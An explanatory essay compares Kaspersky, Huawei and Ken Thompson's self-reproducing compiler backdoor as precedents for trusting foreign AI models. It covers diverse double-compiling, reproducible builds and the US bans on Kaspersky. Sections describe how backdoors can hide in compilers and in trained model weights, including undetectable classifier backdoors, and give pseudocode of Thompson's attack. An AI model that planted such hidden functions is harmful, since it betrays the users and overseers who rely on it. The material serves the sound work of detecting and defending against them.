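# Kaspersky, Huawei and the trusting-trust problem as precedents for foreign AI models

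## Trusting technology that cannot be fully inspected

Governments and companies depend on software and equipment that they did not make and cannot fully examine. When the maker is in a rival country, they have to decide how far to trust it. The cases of Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, and Huawei, a Chinese maker of phone and internet network equipment, have shaped how Western governments make that decision. Governments excluded both companies without publishing proof that either had planted anything in its products. Officials and commentators now apply the same reasoning to Chinese AI models. They often also cite the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who showed in 1984 that reading a program's source code cannot prove that the program is free of malicious code.

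In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that American companies were increasingly building on Chinese AI models. They warned against repeating the experience with Huawei and its smaller Chinese rival ZTE, whose equipment was widely adopted despite an early warning and then required a $5 billion programme to remove. The Trump administration had already shown signs in July that it might ban the most advanced Chinese models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026).

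### Source code, compilers and binaries

Programmers write source code, the human-readable text of a program. Take an electronic door lock whose program contains one rule:

`if code == 4071, open the door`

Anyone who reads that line knows what the lock does, but the lock's processor cannot run it as text. A compiler, which is itself a program, first has to turn the text into a binary, the file that the processor runs. On an Intel-type processor, the comparison with 4071 can become five bytes, which engineers write as 3D E7 0F 00 00. The first byte is the instruction to compare, and the other four hold the number 4071 with its lowest byte first.

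An engineer with a manual can work back from those five bytes to the comparison, but doing the same for a real product is much harder. In *The Huawei and Snowden Questions*, the computer scientist Lysne (2018) put most versions of Windows at several tens of millions of lines of code, and judged that people can understand binaries only with tremendous effort. Companies usually ship the binary and keep the source code secret so that competitors cannot copy their ideas. A supplier may offer to show the source to nervous customers. This helps, but the customer still has to establish that the source they were shown produced the binary they received, and that the compiler added nothing.

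Now suppose the lock's manufacturer slips in a second rule, `if code == 9958, open the door`, and never tells the owner. That is a backdoor: a hidden function, put in on purpose, that gives someone access or control the user did not agree to. The words "on purpose" matter. Ordinary software is full of mistakes that an intruder can exploit, and a bug that opens the door whenever the battery runs low leaves the house just as exposed, yet it reveals nothing about the maker's intentions. From outside, the two can be hard to tell apart. (A careful supplier would make its backdoor look like a bug.)

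Real cases can be even less clear. In 2016 the American security firm Kryptowire found that several models of Android phone were sending full text messages, contact lists and call histories to a server in China without their owners' consent. As Lysne recounts, the code came from a Shanghai company called Adups, which said it had written the code for a Chinese manufacturer. A lawyer for Adups said the code had ended up in phones sold in the United States by mistake. So somebody wrote the function deliberately, but it remains unclear whether anybody meant it for customers in the United States.

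### Model weights

An AI model also arrives as files of numbers, but no programmer wrote the rules those numbers carry out. Suppose the lock's keypad were replaced with a camera and a neural network that opens the door when it recognises the owner's face. The developers would write a fairly short program that runs the network on many photographs and, after each batch, adjusts a large set of numbers to make the answers slightly better. The numbers that result from this training are the model's weights, and they determine how it behaves. The weights contain no line corresponding to "open for this face". That behaviour is spread over many weights, most of which also do other jobs.

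Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, according to *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), and students learn to understand those lines. The trained network is much harder to understand, even though anyone holding it can compute and inspect every part of it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei uses a colleague's phrase to describe such systems as "grown more than they are built".

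A model's size makes it even harder to inspect. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). A person reading one of those numbers every second would need almost 89,000 years to read them all, and would still understand almost nothing about the model.

Researchers have tools that recover part of the meaning of a model's weights, but nobody can currently read weights the way an engineer reads source code. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, reported that its researchers had found over 30 million recognisable concepts inside one medium-sized model, and guessed that even a small model might hold a billion or more. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the company's interpretability team has since moved away from its long-term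 aim of fully understanding how models work and towards safety research that can produce useful results within about 18 months.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own machines. People often call these models "open source", which can mislead. A model's closest equivalent to source code is its training data together with the code that trained it, and developers seldom publish those, as *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) points out. Downloaded weights are closer to a free binary. The Czech cybersecurity agency NÚKIB confused weights with source code in its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek*, which said that the entire source code of the Chinese company's open models was "publicly available and analysable". Anyone can analyse DeepSeek's weights as they could a binary, but with less mature tools.

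A model can have a backdoor without containing a separate rule that an inspector could find. Schneier's *Undetectable Backdoors in Machine-Learning Models* relays a theoretical result about classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. A dishonest trainer can build a classifier that behaves normally but lets the trainer change its answer for any input by altering that input slightly. Without the trainer's secret key, no observer with realistic computing power can detect the backdoor.

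Someone other than the original developer could also add harmful behaviour to a model. People often retrain, compress and re-upload open models, and these long supply chains give a single actor more opportunity to do so, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that developers sign their weights cryptographically so that users can confirm exactly which version they are running. A signature would reveal later tampering by others, but not a behaviour that the developer had trained in before signing.

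### What happens after delivery

Most software changes after the customer buys it. The supplier makes these changes through an update channel, which buyers want because they need fixes for security holes. But a buyer who inspects the product learns only about the version inspected. Lysne argued that trusting a vendor today is not enough, because a later change in the vendor's trustworthiness affects all the equipment it has sold and still updates. The buyer has to believe that the vendor will stay honest for the product's whole lifetime.

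How much control an AI developer keeps depends on how the customer gets the model. Someone who uses DeepSeek through the company's website, app or API (the interface through which other programs send requests to the model) never holds the weights. Every question goes to machines the developer controls, and the developer can replace the model at any time. Someone who downloads the weights can keep their questions on their own machines, and the developer has no built-in way to alter that copy. A July 2026 Lawfare article describes investigators who used an open-weight model on a company's own machines to reconstruct a cyberattack, so none of the company's sensitive data had to leave. Another company can also host the downloaded weights and sell access to the model. The questions then go to that company, and the original developer need not see them.

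NÚKIB based its July 2025 warning on this difference. The warning covers DeepSeek's products on devices that connect to important Czech information systems, but exempts DeepSeek's open models when users run them locally with no way to contact the company's servers. The condition about servers matters because even a local model can send web requests and leak data unless someone blocks its outside communication, according to CSIRT-MU's *Warning*, a notice from a Czech university's security team. Strictly, the software that runs the model opens these connections, or tools that the user lets the model operate do, since the model itself is a file of numbers.

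Losing the update channel protects users of a downloaded model from unwanted changes by its developer, but it also keeps out changes they would want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt a fix and cannot recall existing copies.

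### Three grounds for distrust

Arguments for excluding a foreign supplier tend to run together three claims that need different evidence and have different remedies.

One reason for distrust is that a supplier's government could compel it to act against its customers. Schneier (2019), in *Supply-Chain Security and Trust*, describes the worry that China's government could require Huawei to build backdoors into the 5G routers it sells abroad, then use them to eavesdrop or, in a war, to take control. Fedasiuk, in *China's AI is spreading fast. Here's how to stop the security risks*, extends this concern to AI, because the developers of free, downloadable Chinese models are still subject to the country's National Intelligence Law. Taking a router apart cannot settle this legal and political question, because the government could give the order after the inspection.

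A separate claim is that nobody can check the product well enough to rule out a hidden function. According to an article in War on the Rocks, no certification can guarantee that even a mid-sized AI model has no backdoor. That seems right with present methods, but it applies to American models too. This limit on inspection is a reason to be wary of all suppliers, and it singles out Chinese ones only when combined with the point about compulsion.

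The remaining claim is that the supplier keeps access after delivery, through updates, remote maintenance or a service that runs on the supplier's machines. The buyer can often limit this access, for example by cutting the connection or hosting the product elsewhere.

A product can raise some of these worries without the others. A stone axe from a hostile tribe would have raised only the first, because the buyer could see everything about it. DeepSeek's app raises all three. A DeepSeek model running on a machine with no outside connection raises only the first two. An order from Beijing could affect that model only if it came before the developer released the weights, whereas it could affect a router that takes regular updates at any time.

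### Capability and misconduct

Most of the public evidence in these disputes shows what a supplier, or the government behind it, could do. There is much less evidence of actual misconduct. In 2018, Lysne found no evidence or indication that Huawei, ZTE or any other Chinese vendor had misused its position against customers. That is a sweeping statement, given the Adups phones discussed in the same chapter. For AI, Rest of World reporter Viola Zhou found that as of August 2026 nobody had publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026).

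How much a clean record should reassure buyers depends on how good the inspection was. Volkswagen programmed the electronics in a series of its diesel engines to cut emissions whenever they detected a test, and in ordinary use the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Lysne stresses that the authorities discovered this by studying what the engine did, and that the digital component itself revealed nothing. When misconduct is documented, the party responsible may also not be the one buyers worry about. Files that Edward Snowden leaked showed that the US National Security Agency had manipulated routers and servers made by the American company Cisco so that they sent traffic back to the agency, and no evidence suggests that Cisco knew.

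Discounting a clean record hurts honest suppliers too. Lysne describes a trustworthy vendor that loses contracts because it cannot prove its equipment harmless. To outsiders, such a vendor would look exactly like a guilty one that had hidden its work. Governments may also know more than they publish. The House committees' report has a classified annex, which outsiders can neither rely on heavily nor ignore.

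The Czech cybersecurity agency NÚKIB judged it "highly likely" that China will use DeepSeek's products for intelligence work, in a passage quoted by Tom's Hardware's *Czechia warns that DeepSeek can share all user information with the Chinese*. NÚKIB gave as its reasons China's earlier espionage, its laws and its government's influence over companies. It also cited poor protection of user data, and said it had drawn on its own findings and on information from international partners. The forecast may well be correct, but it is not a finding that DeepSeek has spied on its users.

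### Questions for every case

Kaspersky sold programs, Huawei sells hardware, and an AI developer may give its weights away. Comparing them fairly means putting the same questions to each:

- What did the government fear? "Espionage" and "a wartime shutdown of the phone network" call for different safeguards.
- What did anyone show publicly, and was it capability or misconduct?
- What inspection was possible, who carried it out, and could they tie what they read to what was actually running?
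- What access did the supplier keep after delivery?
- What did the remedy cost, and who paid?

The cost of replacing a product is easy to neglect while the product is still cheap and spreading. The carriers that kept buying Huawei and ZTE equipment after Congress's first warning in 2012 were mostly small and rural, and they bought it because it was affordable and worked. The cost of replacing AI models is harder to estimate. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee argue that a radio on a cell tower can at least be found, whereas people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products that never disclose where it came from. Those copies are far harder to trace than equipment, and the committees expect that replacing them could take months.

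## Ken Thompson's compiler backdoor and the methods that answer it

The Pentagon bought the Multics operating system from the American company Honeywell in the 1970s under a contract that required Honeywell to deliver the source code, so that the Pentagon could compile the system itself. Paul Karger and Roger Schell, who had tested Multics for the US Air Force, had suggested recompiling as a defence against changes smuggled into the binaries. But their 1974 report also explained that an attacker could defeat this defence by putting a backdoor in the compiler, which would then insert malicious code into the operating system whenever anyone compiled it. The backdoor could also copy itself into each new version of the compiler.

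Karger and Schell also tested whether a manufacturer would notice a planted backdoor. They put one into the Multics development system at MIT, but it could do no harm unless one instruction was changed. Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon, as Karger and Schell (2002) recalled in *Thirty Years Later*. Their earlier report had hinted at the backdoor, yet nobody found it until about a year after publication, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors. *Thirty Years Later* also cited a then-recent news story that the Chinese government had similar worries about planted backdoors.

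Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, turned the compiler idea into a working program. He described it in October 1983 in his lecture accepting the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. When he published the lecture as *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), he could not trace where he had read about the idea, so he credited an "Unknown Air Force Document". Karger and Schell later sent him a copy of their report.

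### How clean source produces a corrupted binary

Thompson began with an old student puzzle: write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, gives a solution in the language Python that fits on one line:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The first half stores text under the name `s`, with `%r` marking a gap. The second half prints that text with the gap filled by the text itself, which reproduces the whole line. Thompson needed two properties of such programs, that another program can easily write them and that they can carry any amount of extra material, which they copy along with everything else.

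Thompson next showed that a compiler can retain information that no longer appears in its source. The C compiler was written in C, so an existing compiler has to compile each new version. Suppose programmers want C to accept `\v` as a way of writing the vertical tab, an invisible character that computers store as the number 11. If they add a line to the compiler's source defining `\v` as `\v`, the existing compiler will reject it because it has no definition for the symbol. So they first define `\v` as 11, compile the source and install the new binary. That binary can process `\v`, so they can then replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. The source will compile correctly from then on, even though it no longer contains the number 11.

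Thompson then taught the compiler something much less innocent. In simplified form, his corrupted compiler worked like this:

```
compile(source):
    if source is the login program:
        add a rule that accepts a secret password
    if source is this compiler:
        add both of these rules
    translate source into a binary
```

The login program checks users' passwords, so the rule for it would let Thompson into any account on a machine whose login program was built with this compiler. But anyone who read the compiler's source would see the rule. The other rule let him remove that evidence. He compiled the corrupted source once with an unmodified compiler, installed the resulting binary as the official compiler, and deleted both rules from the source. Whenever anyone used the installed compiler to rebuild the compiler from its clean source, it added both rules to the new binary. To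 do that, it had to carry a complete copy of the rules, including the part that does the copying, which is why Thompson needed the self-printing program.

All the source code in this table is clean, and only the compiler differs:

| Clean source | Honest compiler produces | Thompson's compiler produces |
|---|---|---|
| Login program | Honest login program | Login program with a secret password |
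| Compiler | Honest compiler | Compiler with both rules |

A careful customer could read every line of both programs, find nothing wrong, compile everything personally and still end up with the backdoor.

### Thompson's code

At a conference in March 2023, Thompson said that nobody had ever asked him for the code. Cox, a programmer who worked on the Go language, watched a video of the talk that September and asked him for it. The attack consisted of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script, in files dated June 1975.

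Cox ran the backdoor on an emulator of the Unix of that time. The clean compiler was 10,724 bytes and the corrupted one 12,918. After installing the corrupted compiler, Cox rebuilt both the compiler and the login program from clean source, then logged in with full control of the machine by typing the password "codenih". The attack just looks for particular lines of text in the program being compiled, such as `namep = crypt(pwbuf);` in the login program, and adds its own text after them. Cox had imagined that it would need to analyse the program's structure. It also switches itself off when a user asks to see the compiler's intermediate output, where the additions would be visible. Cox wrote a similar backdoor for the modern Go compiler without much trouble.

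Thompson tried his modified compiler on colleagues at Bell Labs. He arranged for another group there to copy it, and their login program eventually acquired the backdoor. According to *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (2006), examining the binaries didn't help them, because the compiler had also rigged the disassembler, the tool that turns a binary back into readable instructions.

A bug that a more careful attacker would have avoided spoiled Thompson's experiment. The compiler grew by a byte each time it compiled itself, and the group noticed. (Cox points out that Unix rounded binaries up to an even number of bytes, so the file must have grown by two bytes every second time.) They experimented until they broke the self-copying part, which left them with a clean compiler. Thompson wrote in 2021 that he wasn't sure they had ever realised what was going on, the computer scientist David A. Wheeler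 reports on his web page, *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Wheeler uses the page to correct his earlier statement that nobody detected the attack.

### What the argument proves

Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." His demonstration supports the narrower conclusion that if you don't trust the compiler, you can't determine what a binary does by reading source code, including the compiler's own. Recompiling with the same compiler doesn't help. Thompson added that he could have attacked other tools that handle programs, or even microcode (the low-level instructions inside a processor), where a backdoor would be almost impossible to detect.

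Some checks can still detect the backdoor, because it has to exist in the binary. In Cox's reconstruction it added more than 2,000 bytes. Anyone with a clean copy of the compiler could have compared the two files and seen the difference, but it is hard to get a clean copy or to know that you have one.

The attack can also break by accident. If a programmer rewords the line that Thompson's code looks for, the next rebuild produces a clean login program. Wheeler takes little comfort in this fragility, because an attacker can look for many patterns and needs only some of them to keep working. Wheeler also argues that people will keep trusting others' code, just as they rely on others to grow food, and that the real problem was the lack of a practical way to check that code.

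Thompson's argument is easy to over-apply to suppliers who show their source code to a government. A dishonest supplier can show inspectors one set of source code and ship a binary made from another, without needing a self-copying compiler. An inspector who has a trustworthy compiler and complete build instructions can catch this substitution by compiling the source and comparing the result with the shipped product. Thompson's attack matters when the inspector's own compiler might be corrupt.

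### Diverse double-compiling

A backdoor can't be detected just by compiling the suspect compiler's source with another compiler and comparing the two binaries. Different compilers translate the same source into different machine code, so the binaries would differ even if neither compiler had a backdoor, and no general procedure can decide whether two different binaries do the same thing.

Henry Spencer, a programmer, posted a way round this in 1998, in a few sentences, and then forgot about it. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a paper first presented in 2005, worked out the details and carried out the first public test. The suspect in the test was version 0.9.22 of tcc, a small C compiler, and the compiler used to check it was GCC, a much larger and very widely used one. The test goes like this:

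1. Compile tcc's source with the suspect tcc, and check that the result is identical to the suspect binary. This shows that the build is repeatable. A corrupted compiler can pass this check.
2. Compile tcc's source with GCC. The result, which we can call tcc-G, will contain different machine code from the suspect binary, but should behave in the same way because it comes from the same source.
3. Compile tcc's source again, this time with tcc-G.
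4. Compare the result of step 3 with the suspect binary, byte by byte.

If we write c(s, X) for the binary that compiler X produces from source s, the test asks whether

c(s, c(s, GCC)) = tcc

where s is tcc's source code. The two should match because a compiler's output depends on what the compiler does, and tcc-G should do exactly what an honest tcc does. The suspect never runs during steps 2 and 3, so it has no opportunity to insert anything. If it contained Thompson's two rules, they would be missing from the freshly built version, and the files would differ.

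The files differed on Wheeler's first attempt because of two ordinary bugs in tcc. One made tcc use a six-byte form of certain instructions where tcc-G correctly used a three-byte form. The other left whatever data was already in the two unused bytes of a number that needed ten bytes but occupied twelve. Once Wheeler had worked around both bugs, the files matched exactly.

This showed that the procedure worked, but it was weak evidence that tcc was clean. Wheeler had used the same copy of GCC to build the first tcc in the chain and to check the last one. If that GCC had contained a backdoor aimed at tcc, both builds of tcc could have inherited it, and the files would still have matched.

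### Harder tests

Wheeler (2010), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a dissertation completed in 2009, extended the method to compilers built by a different compiler and formally proved that it works if its assumptions hold. Wheeler also tried the method on a corrupt compiler. Wolfgang Goerigk had written two compilers for a version of the language Lisp, one honest and one with a Thompson-style backdoor. Both could rebuild themselves from the honest source code, so both would have passed an ordinary self-test. When Wheeler checked them using a separate Lisp system called clisp, only the honest one matched. Comparing the two files quickly revealed code that looked for a login program.

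GCC was a much bigger job. Wheeler first hoped to test the copy that came with Fedora, a version of Linux, but Fedora hadn't recorded enough information for anyone to rebuild it exactly. So Wheeler built a new copy of GCC 3.0.4 and tested it with Intel's C compiler, icc, which couldn't compile several newer versions of GCC. The name of the folder that held the files turned out to affect the binary. GCC's build process also reused a library that its documentation implied would be rebuilt, so the finished compiler contained code generated by two different compilers. Finding that fault took a long time, but the test eventually succeeded.

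An honest supplier with untidy build records could easily fail a test like this, and British inspectors later struggled to match Huawei's binaries to its source code. A failed match shows that at least one of the test's assumptions was false but not which one, so someone has to investigate before accusing anybody.

### What the test assumes

Diverse double-compiling needs a second compiler that gives the same meaning to the suspect compiler's source code as the suspect compiler does. That source code must also define a compiler that always produces the same output from the same input, and the tester must control any settings that affect the result. The computer that runs the test and compares the files must be trustworthy too, and Wheeler recommends using an isolated machine.

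The second compiler can have bugs and even backdoors, as long as none of them affects this particular test. The tester also has the big advantage of choosing it after the attacker has finished work. A compiler that predates the suspect compiler is unlikely to contain a backdoor aimed at it, provided the old copy is genuine. The tester could also use a different kind of processor, or write a slow and simple compiler just for the test. To be sure of evading detection, an attacker would have to corrupt every compiler the tester might use, and in matching ways.

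Cox concludes that when the files match, either both compilers are clean or both contain the same backdoor. Wheeler says that, unless someone has formally proved the second compiler correct, the result is like proof in a court of law, which becomes stronger as independent witnesses agree.

Even after a match, someone still has to read the source code. In 2016 users discovered that Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly inserting usage-reporting code into the programs it compiled. Wheeler notes that the test wouldn't normally catch something like that, because it only establishes that the source accurately describes the binary. Reviewers also need to read the source of every version. An attacker could add a self-copying backdoor to the source of one release and remove it from the next, after the compromised compiler had built its successor.

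Wheeler's method can cover an entire operating system if the tester has all the source code. The supplier wouldn't have to publish it, because a government body could run the test privately and publish the digital fingerprints of the approved binaries. Hardware is harder to test because comparing two chips is not as simple as comparing two files. AI developers seldom publish the training data and code that a comparable test of their models' weights would need.

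### Reproducible builds

Diverse double-compiling depends on reproducible builds, which produce an identical binary every time. Many programs fail this test for trivial reasons. Compilers and build tools may record the time, the user's name or the current folder in the binary. When Cox first rebuilt Thompson's compiler, the old and new versions differed only because one contained the filename `ccevil.c` and the other `cc.c`.

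Once a developer has removed these differences, anyone can compile the published source and check the official binary against the result. This also protects against attacks on the developer's build computers. In the SolarWinds attack, malware called SUNSPOT inserted a backdoor into the company's network management software, Orion, while the company was compiling it. An independent rebuild on a clean machine would have produced a different binary. But if everyone rebuilds with the same corrupted compiler, they will all get the same corrupted binary, which is the problem Wheeler's test is meant to solve.

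Some important projects have made their builds reproducible. Anyone can rebuild Tails, a privacy-focused operating system, and compare the result with the official download. The Go team published programs that check its compiler and related tools, and used them to verify the version shipped with Ubuntu, a popular form of Linux, without running Ubuntu. Telegram, the messaging service, offers reproducible builds of its phone apps, though as of early 2021 it considered them somewhat experimental.

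Cox observed in 2023 that almost nobody compares the binaries of open-source systems with their source, and that most people also run many programs whose source they can't get. But one competent outsider who publishes a mismatch can warn everyone else, as long as the developer has made the comparison possible.

### Building from a tiny seed

Another way to deal with a compiler you don't trust is to build a new one without it, starting from a program small enough to read. *Bootstrapping a C compiler* (2018) points out that the chain of compilers built with earlier compilers does end, because somebody could write the first program by hand in machine code. The article imagines a first program that only turns typed hexadecimal digits, the notation engineers use for bytes, into the bytes themselves. The builder could use that program to make a slightly more capable one, and carry on until they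 had a full C compiler.

Guix, a free operating system, put this into practice in 2023 with a seed of 357 bytes. If each instruction took five bytes, like the comparison in the door lock, that would be about 70 instructions, few enough for a patient engineer to check in full. The process also relied on the computer's processor and a ready-made copy of Guile, the language Guix uses for its build instructions, and the check covers neither. Few other operating systems have adopted the approach so far, but Wheeler's page lists a January 2026 project by Laurent Huberdeau that builds its C tools starting from the shell, the standard command language on Unix-like systems.

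GNU Mes, a small C compiler written for this purpose, is one link in Guix's chain. Its developers have also used diverse double-compiling, building it on three operating systems with three major versions of GCC and getting identical binaries each time. Wheeler calls this the first publicly acknowledged use of the method by anyone but himself, but thinks it adds only limited confidence because the GCC versions share a common ancestry and the operating systems share many components. The developers later got the same result with tcc, though Wheeler found the details sketchy.

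The Go team has a different way to avoid relying on one binary. Anyone can start with Go 1.4, whose compiler is written in C, use it to compile Go 1.5, and continue up to the current release. No version has to compile itself, so a backdoor that exists only in a recent Go binary would show up as a mismatch with the binary built this way. The C compiler used at the start could still infect Go 1.4, but someone worried about that could repeat the process with a different C compiler and check whether the results agree.

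### Infected tools in practice

Attackers have corrupted real development tools, usually by simpler means than Thompson's. The best-known case is XcodeGhost, discovered in 2015. Attackers persuaded developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's software for making iPhone and iPad apps. The counterfeit added malicious code to the apps they built with it, and those apps, including the messaging app WeChat and the game Angry Birds 2, reached Apple's App Store. The security firm FireEye estimated that XcodeGhost affected more than 4,000 apps.

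Security companies found XcodeGhost by examining finished apps. Developers couldn't have found it by reading their own source code, as Thompson warned. But XcodeGhost worked without his self-copying trick, because the developers had installed the counterfeit copy of Xcode themselves. They could stop the infection by switching to Apple's genuine version and rebuilding their apps. Apple makes independent checks of iPhone apps difficult by encrypting even free ones, so outsiders can't easily get the binary to compare it with a fresh build.

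A subtler attack came to light in March 2019 as part of an operation called ShadowHammer. The attackers targeted at least three gaming companies and changed a single line in the companies' copies of Visual Studio. When a developer compiled a program that used a particular Microsoft library, Visual Studio used a malicious file with a similar name instead. Kaspersky, whose own trustworthiness was by then in dispute, uncovered the operation.

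There is also one account of a full Thompson-style attack outside Bell Labs, though it rests on a programmer's recollection in an online forum. Mike Stute described spending 15 days trying to change a program that kept putting unwanted messages back into its own source code. Stute traced the problem to the compiler, but rebuilding it from source didn't help because a former graduate student had rigged it to reinfect itself. The compiler also added a secret password to the login program.

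## Kaspersky's removal from US government computers, 2017–2018

By the time Kaspersky's researchers uncovered ShadowHammer, US law barred every federal agency from using the company's products. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had ordered most agencies to remove them in September 2017, and Congress passed a broader ban that November. DHS had not found that Kaspersky had done anything wrong, but it maintained that the risk existed either way.

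Kaspersky was a large company, and the US government was one of its smaller customers. Eugene Kaspersky founded it in 1997 and ran it from Moscow. By 2017 it had more than 400 million users, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), the first of two rulings in the company's lawsuits over the bans. Customers in the United States and Western Europe accounted for $374 million of its $633 million in annual sales, according to a New York Times article that the Anchorage Daily News reprinted as *How Israel caught Russian hackers scouring the world for U.S. secrets* (2017). But Kaspersky told the court that federal agencies' active licences were worth less than $54,000, about 0.03% of its American subsidiary's annual US sales. For a company that sells security, losing the government's trust was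 more serious than losing those sales.

### The directive

Members of Congress began publicly asking about Kaspersky in early 2017. At a Senate hearing in May, Senator Marco Rubio asked the heads of six intelligence agencies whether they would install its software on their own computers, and all six said no. In July the agency that manages federal purchasing took Kaspersky off its list of pre-approved vendors. Eugene Kaspersky wrote to DHS that month to offer information and help with any investigation, and the company offered to show officials its source code. DHS replied in August that it would be in touch again shortly. The company heard nothing more from DHS until 13 September, when it learned that DHS had ordered its products off federal computers.

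The order was a binding operational directive, which DHS can issue to protect federal systems from a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, in the words of the statute that DHS quoted in the Federal Register (2017). Reasonable suspicion is a much lower bar than proof of misconduct. The Department of Homeland Security's *BOD 17-01* set three deadlines:

- Within 30 days, agencies had to find any Kaspersky products on their systems and report them.
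- Within 60 days, they had to send DHS a plan for removing the products.
- After 90 days, on 12 December, they had to start carrying out the plan and report on progress every 30 days until they finished.

Agencies only had to begin removing Kaspersky software by 12 December, though some news reports treated that date as the deadline for finishing. Fourteen agencies reported finding Kaspersky products, and some had already removed them on their own initiative.

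The directive did not apply to national security systems or to certain military and intelligence systems. It also did not cover Kaspersky's threat reports and staff training, or Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, which an agency might not know it had.

Acting Secretary Elaine Duke, who issued the directive, wrote that the danger was that Russia could exploit the access the products provided, with or without Kaspersky's cooperation. She wrote that this danger existed "regardless of whether Kaspersky-branded products already have been used" for malicious purposes. Duke had also seen classified information that supported the decision, but said the unclassified evidence was enough.

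Duke considered and rejected debarment, the ordinary procedure for excluding a government contractor. Debarment would have stopped new contracts for a limited time but left the installed software running and receiving updates.

Kaspersky could respond before removal began. It sent DHS a long rebuttal on 10 November, arguing that the case against it relied on anonymous and uncorroborated sources and that it posed no more risk than similar companies. Its representatives met DHS officials on 29 November and discussed topics including possible ways to mitigate the risk. Duke confirmed the directive without changes a week later.

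### Section 1634

President Trump signed the annual defence act for 2018 on 12 December 2017, the day agencies had to start removing Kaspersky's software. From 1 October 2018, section 1634 of the act prohibited every part of the federal government from using any hardware, software or services that Kaspersky had developed "in whole or in part". Senator Jeanne Shaheen had proposed the ban as an amendment.

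The new law closed the directive's gaps by covering military and intelligence systems and, with the phrase "in whole or in part", banning Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. Procurement officials extended the ban to contractors, who may not use Kaspersky products to create data or other work for the government. That rule was still in the March 2026 edition of the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *4.2002 Prohibition*.

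Kaspersky Lab (2017) objected that other companies' software, some of it more widely used in government, could also have exploitable flaws, and that Congress had singled it out because of its headquarters' location. The second objection is close to the government's own view, since Kaspersky's location put it within reach of Russian law.

### What antivirus software can do

The least disputed evidence against Kaspersky was how antivirus software works. To find malicious programs, it needs permission to read almost every file on a computer. It compares those files with signatures, patterns that identify known malware. When it finds a match, or something suspicious, it may send a copy to the company, where analysts study it, write new signatures and send them to all customers. A customer who blocked this traffic would soon have poor protection.

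DHS specialists warned that whoever controlled Kaspersky's antivirus software could take a file under the pretext of checking it for malware, install malicious code disguised as a security update, or make the software ignore an intruder's tools. None of this would require Kaspersky to plant a backdoor beforehand, because the software already has the necessary access.

According to the Anchorage Daily News, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, banned its analysts from using Kaspersky at work largely because the agency had exploited antivirus software in its own operations abroad.

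This evidence showed what Kaspersky could do, but it applied equally to its competitors. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) acknowledged this in a 2017 memo, which it later released with heavy redactions. A reader's comment on Schneier's *2017 ODNI Memo on Kaspersky Labs* (2024) quotes the memo as saying that invasive access was "a characteristic which is not exclusive to Kaspersky Lab". According to the memo, Kaspersky differed from its competitors because Russian law would require it to cooperate with the intelligence services' requests for data.

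### What Russian law required

DHS argued that Russian law gave the Federal Security Service (FSB), the main successor to the KGB, several ways to use Kaspersky. The FSB could compel a company to assist it, place its own officers there if the company agreed, and intercept communications passing through Russian networks. It also issued licences that Kaspersky needed, so it could apply pressure without a formal order. Peter Maggs, a law professor at the University of Illinois, supported this reading in a report that DHS commissioned.

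Kaspersky hired its own expert, Kaj Hober, a Swedish professor who had studied Soviet and Russian law for more than 30 years. Hober completed his *Report of Prof Dr Kaj Hober* in January 2019, after the court cases had ended. He argued that some of the laws Maggs discussed did not apply to Kaspersky. For example, he said the company did not have the duties of a communications provider because it did not carry messages between internet users. He also found nothing in the law on investigations that obliged private companies to install FSB equipment.

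But Hober agreed with DHS on the most important point, that Article 15 of the law on the FSB requires private companies to assist the service if it asks them to, within the limits the law sets. Hober stressed those limits and pointed out that prosecutors and courts could review what the FSB did. That offers little reassurance to an American agency deciding whether to trust Kaspersky, because the agency would depend on Russian institutions to restrain Russian intelligence.

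The argument that Russia could intercept Kaspersky's data was weaker than the argument that it could compel the company to hand data over. Sean Kanuck, an expert witness at a House hearing, said that Russian surveillance laws could let the Russian government get at US federal computers through Kaspersky without the company's willing involvement. Kaspersky answered that it encrypted the files its software sent back. Strong encryption would stop someone who only tapped the line, but it would not help if the FSB could order the company to hand over the files after they arrived.

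The legal evidence established that the FSB could make such a request, and Kaspersky's own expert accepted the basic duty to assist. None of this showed that the FSB had ever made one.

### The stolen NSA files

The most serious allegation appeared on 5 October 2017, three weeks after the directive. *Russian Hackers Stole NSA Data on U.S. Cyber Defense* (Lubold and Harris, 2017), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that hackers working for the Russian government had stolen details of how the United States breaks into foreign networks and defends its own. An NSA contractor had taken the files home and put them on a computer that ran Kaspersky's software. According to unnamed sources, the hackers appeared to have targeted the contractor after identifying the files through that software.

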